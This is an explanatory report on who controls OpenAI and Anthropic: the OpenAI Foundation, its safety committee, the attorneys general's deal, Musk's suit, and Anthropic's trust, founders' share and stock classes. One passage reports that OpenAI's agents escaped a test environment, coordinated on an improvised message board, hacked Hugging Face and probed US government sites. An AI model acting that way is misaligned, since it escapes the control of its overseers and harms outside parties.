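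The board's mistakes probably caused the dismissal to fail because OpenAI depended on outside money, but a dismissal handled differently might have succeeded. The directors might have kept much of the staff if they had first commissioned an inquiry, published its findings and secured Murati's support. They could also have waited a few weeks until employees had sold their shares. Secrecy ruled out most of these precautions, and the directors thought they needed it because Altman could have organised against them if he had found out.

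The new board was less focused on AI safety than the old one. Nadella had proposed mostly general business leaders, and testified that he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the court that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after it considered WilmerHale's findings and unanimously endorsed him and Brockman as OpenAI's leaders.

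## A charity in control: OpenAI's Foundation and the state attorneys general

A year after Altman's return, OpenAI's leaders proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. They dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whom campaigners had urged to intervene.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more power over OpenAI than over Meta or xAI, because they can enforce its parent charity's purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. The California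 Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is based on this authority.

After a complaint, either attorney general can investigate, oppose a transaction, set conditions for allowing it or go to court, but no critic can force them to act.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, and would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

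Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October, after news of the plan got out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI policy advocates and former OpenAI employees asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. The signatories argued that nonprofit control let OpenAI use market forces without being overwhelmed by them, and that giving up that control would threaten its purpose.

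On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. A week later, the Not For Private Gain campaigners objected in another letter that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its charter said so. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with the law and said that some of the arguments in a petition against it came from Musk's pending lawsuit.

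In late October, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised restructuring, in return for about twenty commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
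| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Decisions about AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The investors also benefited, because they now hold ordinary stock with no limit on its value. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got about 27% of the company and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

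### Why the nonprofit stayed in control

Jennings says that she and Bonta prompted the reversal. OpenAI gave credit to conversations with civic leaders as well as with the two offices.

The attorneys general probably mattered most, because OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objection. Investors unintentionally strengthened the states' position by setting a deadline. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A long court fight with either state could have cost OpenAI the other $20 billion.

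The campaigners' influence is harder to judge. Jennings opened her review six months before the April letter, so the letter did not prompt it. But in the May letter, the campaigners objected that the company's directors would not have to put the mission first, and the October deal partly fixed this by requiring them to do so on safety and security. The states' lawyers may have thought of that requirement on their own, though the campaigners had already argued for it publicly.

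Musk's influence is also uncertain. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected it, but the offer made the roughly $30 billion stake then reportedly under discussion look small. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover. Keeping the nonprofit in control thus also protected OpenAI's leaders from Musk. In March a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while Musk's suit was pending, but offered him an early trial, so OpenAI still faced some risk.

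Bonta had more than AI safety to consider, since a large employer that might leave the state also has influence over an elected official. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. Asianet Newsable, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman had personally assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand, and that this helped clear the way for the deal.

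### What the Foundation's special share allows

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and the power to remove them. This stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% of the ordinary equity. The campaigners Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still choose OpenAI Group's directors.

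New investment therefore shrinks the Foundation's stake in the company without reducing its control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought newly issued shares, existing stakes shrank to 730/852 of their former size, and the Foundation's would have fallen from 26% to about 22.3%. Not For Private Gain (2026) values that stake at roughly $190 billion.

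Other shareholders have one way to challenge the Foundation's choices. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, or about 86% if its stake is now 22.3%.

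The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission, sell material assets or weaken the Class N rights. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for stock used in acquisitions.

These protections depend on the Foundation's board, which may give up the Class N stock under California's memorandum. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The memorandum doesn't give Bonta a veto over those steps, but the notice gives him time to review them and go to court. OpenAI must pay for the experts he hires to do so, and it cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

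Altman is harder to dismiss than he was in 2023, when the votes of four of the nonprofit's six directors were enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, of bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025. The bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. There seem to be eight such directors, so six would have to agree.

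The Foundation can get around this by replacing the company's directors. If a simple majority is enough, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could appoint a new company board willing to dismiss Altman. They would need to be very sure of their decision, because when the board dismissed him in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government adviser, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026.

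This overlap is the main weakness of the arrangement. As directors of the charity, the nine must serve its mission, but on the company's board they must also consider shareholders, except in decisions about safety and security. The Foundation could remove them from the company's board for neglecting the mission, but only if some of them voted to remove themselves or their colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. This argument has some merit. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors found out too late how employees and Microsoft would react, and directors who also oversee the business should know more about both. But directors who are responsible for the company's revenue may find it harder to decide that the company should stop.

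Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company is a large customer, and so are the banks run by David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its board decides who counts as independent.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, also cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Few of the people in charge of the charity are therefore without financial ties to the industry it is supposed to restrain, though none of this proves that a director has put private interests first.

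The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards by requiring that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, and the report card counts the condition as met. OpenAI had said that an existing director would "transition" off the company's board, and California's memorandum also refers to a "current" Foundation director. OpenAI instead brought in Christiano, a safety expert, but nobody left the company's board.

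The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it failed to make the dismissal last, and Kolter has since testified that his committee delayed two models. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen therefore went too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism is more convincing for the company's commercial decisions, where the directors with two roles have no obligation to put the mission first.

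### Can the safety committee stop a release?

The committee has clear legal authority under the agreements with both states to require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model passes the company's own safety thresholds. On such questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

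The committee existed before the restructuring. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, one of its early reasoning models. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

The committee's power over training is less clear. The agreements let it oversee the safety of both "development and deployment", but mention halting only for releases. An order to stop training would have to count as a measure to reduce risk or fall under the committee's contractual approval right. The contract and a September 2024 board resolution would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither. Not For Private Gain has asked for both.

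The committee also depends on the company for much of its information. Kolter receives whatever information the company's board gets, and the company must supply the Foundation with staff and resources at no charge. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

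### The committee during the incidents of 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He recalled no resistance from the company. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were or how long the delays lasted.

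A harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board as early as May. In late June they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

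The attorneys general had wanted the Foundation to supervise decisions of this kind. The campaigners could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

OpenAI then slowed down several times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Days later it announced another training pause, which OpenAI said ended on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon,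 2026) reported that this announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

The press accounts describe all of these as the company's decisions. The committee may have demanded them, approved them or simply heard about them, so they are poor evidence for or against the Foundation's oversight. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after an embarrassing attack. Altman was also calling for slower AI development by then, as were Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose companies are not controlled by a charity.

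Critics also object that OpenAI has removed references to safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version did not mention safety. The change is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it has little effect on the Foundation's legal duties, which follow from the mission in its certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general required that mission to stay the same.

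### Musk's suit and the subpoenas to critics

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. In May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long to bring his claims, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose. It also does not stop either attorney general from enforcing the 2025 agreements.

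Even so, critics learned a lot from the trial. It produced Kolter's account of the delayed models, Taylor's description of the Foundation and Schizer's analysis of the rules for dismissing Altman. OpenAI's leaders must also meet with the attorneys general, but those meetings are private, so the public would probably not have learned any of this from them.

The suit also gave OpenAI a way to put pressure on its critics. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups, by NBC News's count. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had signed Not For Private Gain's letters, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group.

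OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying his supporters. Its demand for messages about a state bill is much harder to connect to his lawsuit. Answering a subpoena takes a small organisation time and money whatever the reason for it, and others may decide that criticising OpenAI is not worth the trouble. The subpoena evidently did not deter Calvin, who also signed the campaign's reports of November 2025 and September 2026.

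### Investigations after the deal

The attorneys general continued to scrutinise OpenAI after they approved the restructuring. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In July 2026 they wrote that Bonta's office had answered their public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation was about. In September Bonta's office announced that it was looking into the Hugging Face attack.

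Other states are also scrutinizing OpenAI, but most are using powers that would apply equally to Meta or xAI. In June a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Florida sued the company and Altman the same month over alleged deception and harm to users.

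Delaware and California could ask a court to enforce the charity's duties. If the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the states could argue that its members had failed the mission. Neither state has yet brought such a case, so it is unclear how much a judge would demand of the directors. The states' agreements with OpenAI may help, because a missed deadline or an unpublished report is easier to prove than a breach of the directors' duty to humanity.

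### The planned stock market listing

AP (2026) reported that in early June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing. EyesOnOpenAI then asked the SEC in a letter to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its governance.

The coalition's argument is unusual for safety campaigners because it appeals to investors' self-interest. Buyers of OpenAI stock would own part of a company whose controlling charity must put its mission above the share price. A court could also decide that the charity received too little for what it gave up in 2025 and order the company to give it more shares. Aguilar and Bracy say no independent appraiser confirmed that the price was fair.

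OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously. Delaware also hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. The campaigners have a stronger case when they ask for more disclosure. The Foundation holds a warrant that will bring it "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many shares that would be. If the total number of shares stays the same, a tenfold rise from the valuation of about $500 billion at the time of the deal would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

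A listing would let critics buy stock, read audited accounts and, if the SEC's rule survives, make shareholder proposals. It would also bring in many more investors who want growth. These investors could not appoint directors, but they could join a two-thirds vote to remove some, and a falling share price would put pressure on the rest. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

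In September 2026 Altman ruled out going public that year, citing AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Money may also have become a factor since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested.

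## Who controls Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic went public while OpenAI was still delaying its own listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each by the time the offering closed on 20 November 2026. That comes to about $93.5 billion. The shares carry votes, but Anthropic warned in its registration statement that Class A holders generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote".

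Two small groups control Anthropic. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, and seven co-founders hold a majority of the vote on most other matters. Some decisions need the agreement of both groups.

### How the trust came to elect most of the board

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but at first its founders and investors chose all the directors. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, Anthropic created a new kind of stock, Class T, for a trust whose trustees own no part of the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the aim was to give directors better incentives to balance profit with public benefit when a decision could affect people far beyond the company.

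The trustees' power to elect directors grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original schedule, under which they could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven members. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of them to February 2026.

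The trustees were slow to fill their board seats. Their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025. Kreps resigned in May 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the trustees had not replaced him five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust: Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

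With three directors on each side, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So from May until at least early October, the trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one. The trustees could have secured it themselves by appointing another director.

Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that the trust needs a further approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, the trustees could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

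### What the trustees can do between elections

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop the company's decisions, though the trust can stop them only indirectly. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order the company to hold back a model. They can advise the board and the executives, and if the board ignores their advice, they can remove the directors they elected and choose others.

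The trustees need to hear about a decision before they can do any of this, so they have a right to advance notice of some important actions. In the charter that applied shortly before the listing, loops found that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The right doesn't cover an ordinary product launch, so trustees who worry about one depend on news reports or what directors and executives tell them.

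OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's Trust, since it can halt a release itself. Unlike OpenAI's directors, the directors Anthropic's trustees elect must consider shareholders' financial interests even when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has five positions, one of them vacant at the time of the listing. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

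- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October 2026

Only Shah remains from the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023. One of the others, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Turnover has been especially fast in 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but he was no longer a trustee by October. When Anthropic listed, half of the trustees had served less than six months.

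Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three subjects well but, unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a safety research background could still recognise that executives are ignoring safety test results. But they would find it harder to tell whether a critic's technical objection is right, and may rely on the company's own staff to explain it.

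Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Each serves for a year and may be reappointed any number of times. The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before making an appointment. This gives directors a chance to object, though Zinner describes only a duty to give notice. The short terms make it easy for a majority to drop a trustee who neglects the job, but also one who keeps raising awkward questions.

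The trustees have no shares, but they are not entirely separate from the company's work. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said he would also contribute to its economic research. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a large shareholding would be, and it may help him learn how the company operates. But he is still advising researchers at a company whose leaders he may one day have to oppose.

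### The founders' share

The founders' power is newer than the Trust's. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. The next month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

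The result was a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. A limited liability company owns the share, and its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

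A majority of the seven members decides how to cast the vote, so Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, and any four of the others can outvote him. He therefore has much less personal power than Zuckerberg or Musk.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the Class A vote, so the Class A shareholders in effect decide. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' share splits the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie unless someone abstains, but six can split three to three, so the public's votes are more likely to matter after a founder has left.

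The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then the share stays at the full 50.1%, however few founders are left. If only three remained, two could direct it. After the share lapsed, Class A holders would have the whole general vote and could elect three directors, while the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until the share lapses, and the trust to run it afterward.

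Unlike Zuckerberg's or Musk's majority, the founders' 50.1% stays the same however much new voting stock the company issues.

The founders also need very little of Anthropic's stock to keep this power. When the company filed, each owned about 240 million Class A shares. Together they owned about 1.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of his or her stake, which would reduce their combined holding to about 2%. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. They would then own about 0.2% of the company and cast 50.1% of the general vote.

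Donors can also keep the votes on shares they give to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote stock belonging to charities.

### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
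| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name, gives its holders almost no control, although they own much of the company. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%. Their shares become ordinary Class A stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry no general vote.

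The partners have other ways to influence the company. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google provided part of the money it had already agreed to by buying $10 billion of stock at the time of the listing, and Zinner puts its remaining available financing at another $10 billion. A long safety pause that cut revenue could presumably make this money harder to get. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

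Class E, the most unusual of the five, gives employees no money, and they lose it if they join a competitor. Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections. But it may be the most important of the special classes in a serious dispute, because employees can apparently help the founders overrule the trust.

### Dismissing the chief executive

The board appoints and dismisses Anthropic's chief executive, and four of its seven directors make a majority. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and try again. The founders could not stop this by removing the trust's directors, because only the holder of the Class T share can remove them.

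The trust can do this on its own only if all four of its board seats are filled. In the summer of 2026 it had only three directors, so it would have needed a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Dario Amodei probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

Amodei would still have considerable power if he lost his job. He would remain a director as long as the founders supported him, and the dismissal itself would not remove his vote within the founders' company. His sister would still chair the board unless the directors replaced her. Anthropic's trustees would also face founders with a majority of the general vote, and perhaps a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's directors could not make Altman's dismissal last, even though they faced no founders with such voting power.

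On paper, Amodei is easier to remove than Altman, Zuckerberg or Musk is today, because a bare majority of the board can dismiss him and the founders cannot replace that majority.

### The other directors and the charter

The founders decide who fills the remaining three seats. Even if all the public shareholders united behind a rival candidate, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. The trust has no vote in these elections, so it cannot keep any particular person off the board, though it can make sure the founders' three directors are in the minority.

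Neither the trust's directors nor the founders can normally change the charter alone. Under Delaware law, the board must first adopt an amendment, and shareholders holding a majority of the votes must then approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The trust's directors can block an amendment in the board vote, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. If an amendment would harm the special rights of a class of shares, that class generally gets a separate vote as well.

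The founders could drop the public benefit from Anthropic's charter only if at least one of the trust's four directors joined their own three. The trust's directors could adopt an amendment abolishing the founders' share over the other directors' objections, but the founders would then vote it down. Public shareholders would have a say in either case only if the founders were deadlocked.

A sale of the whole company requires the same two steps, so the founders can block a takeover that every other shareholder wants, and the trust's directors can block one even if the founders support it. This is probably the clearest benefit of giving power to both groups, because a buyer who wanted to shut down Anthropic's safety work would have to persuade two groups with different reasons to refuse.

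### Overriding the trust

All this assumes the trust keeps its powers. From the beginning, Anthropic's design has included provisions, which it calls "failsafe", that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The size of that majority, and who counts towards it, may matter more than any other part of the structure.

The rules for overriding the trust have changed over time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), based on the charter the site obtained from the state of Delaware, found thresholds of 75% and 85% for changing the trust's provisions. Press reports before the listing also gave a threshold of 85% of the voting power. By September 2026 the charter no longer gave shareholders a way to override the trust. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trustees and a supermajority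 of several classes of shares. loops presumed that the power to dissolve the trust had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret.

Mowshowitz read the October registration statement closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His conclusion is a better guide to the present than the 85% figure, which predates the founders' and employees' special shares.

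The two rules would protect the trust to very different degrees. Suppose first that overriding it took a fraction *t* of the whole general vote. The founders start with 50.1%, so they would need this fraction of the Class A votes:

(*t* − 0.501) / 0.499

With a threshold of 85%, that comes to 69.9%. At least a third of Anthropic's stock is non-voting Class N, so the founders' tenth of the company gives them roughly 15% of the Class A votes. To reach 69.9%, they would need about 65% of the remaining Class A votes, and a shareholder who did not vote would count against them.

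Many shareholders do not vote. At Meta's meeting in May 2026, only about 70% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control were cast on the proposal for equal voting rights. With the same turnout among Anthropic's other shareholders, the founders would need about 92% of the votes those shareholders cast. They might get that if the trustees had done something that horrified nearly everybody, but not in an ordinary disagreement about safety. With a 75% threshold, the founders would need only about 41% of the other Class A votes if every shareholder voted, or nearly 59% of those cast at Meta's turnout.

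If Mowshowitz is right, the founders have to persuade their own employees rather than outside investors. Anthropic's employees don't simply follow the founders, and many joined because of the company's promises about safety. But their jobs depend on the executives, and they never meet most of the trustees. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit to bring Altman back, whereas Anthropic's might be able to defeat the trustees in a vote with Class E stock.

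The employees' part in the rule also protects the trust from the founders. The seven founders cannot overrule the trust by themselves, and staff who thought they had abandoned the company's mission could refuse to help. Under either rule, investors could not overrule the trust without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote.

### The argument that the trust was powerless

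Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power. A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust, but Anthropic had not disclosed how large a supermajority was required. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to abolish it as soon as it got in their way. The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could also go to court to enforce the trust's terms, though it was unclear what that would involve.

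One reader offered an innocent explanation for part of this. Requiring shareholders to have held their stock for some time could stop an activist from buying in, complaining that safety was costing too much, and using the trust's own rules against it. Those who described the design in 2023 answered the larger objection by calling the supermajority a failsafe against the trustees themselves. They said that nobody had tried this arrangement before at a company of this kind, and that five people whom nobody else can remove could make a terrible mistake.

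AI Lab Watch obtained the charter later that year and reported that the thresholds were the only new information of moderate importance. The site called it "a small positive update" that the thresholds were high and the charter contained nothing worse, but it thought its other concerns still stood.

An older version of the charter also supported the sceptics' case. According to loops, it required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director whom investors had elected. A majority chosen by the trust, whether three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (about 57%), would therefore have needed the vote of at least one director chosen by someone else. The rule was no longer in the charter by September 2026, though loops suspected that the investors' director had kept some powers under a separate contract.

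The filings of October and November answered much of the 2024 argument. Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, Rijo reports, so outsiders can now read the terms. Amazon and Google hold stock without general votes, so they cannot outvote anyone. The trustees have the right to elect most of the board, which the post had described as a promise for 2027. This gives the trust power, because it can replace a majority of the directors and, through them, the chief executive.

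The sceptics suspected that people with a financial interest in Anthropic could get rid of the trust if it became too inconvenient, and on Mowshowitz's reading they were right. But the danger to the trust now comes from the founders and staff, not from the investors the sceptics had in mind. The trust offers strong protection against shareholders forcing reluctant founders to cut corners. If the founders themselves want to cut corners, it protects the public only as long as enough employees are unwilling to side with them.

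### Why Anthropic added the founders' share

Anthropic wrote in its filing that it believes the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's sources gave a more practical reason, to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The two reasons are consistent if the founders are more committed to safety than the average investor. That may well be true today, but the share has no time limit, so the founders could keep it for decades.

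The trust already prevented investors from choosing most of the board. Without the founders' share, public shareholders would have elected three of the seven directors and had a say over mergers and charter changes, but they could not have taken control. So the founders' 50.1% of the vote protects the mission less than it might seem to. Its main effects are to keep impatient investors out of a minority of board seats and to make it impossible for them to attack the trust. The founders themselves gain much more, because without their share they would have had roughly 15% of the general vote.

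Lichtenberg notes that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. Pension funds objected that SpaceX set no time limit on its extra votes, and that objection applies to Anthropic too. Wise objects that public shareholders must trust the founders' stewardship because they cannot change it by voting.

Those terms seem to have deterred few investors. The underwriters used their full option to sell extra shares, and the stock closed at $88.91 on the day the offering was completed, about 7% above the offering price. Buyers are also used to such terms. According to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years,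 while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

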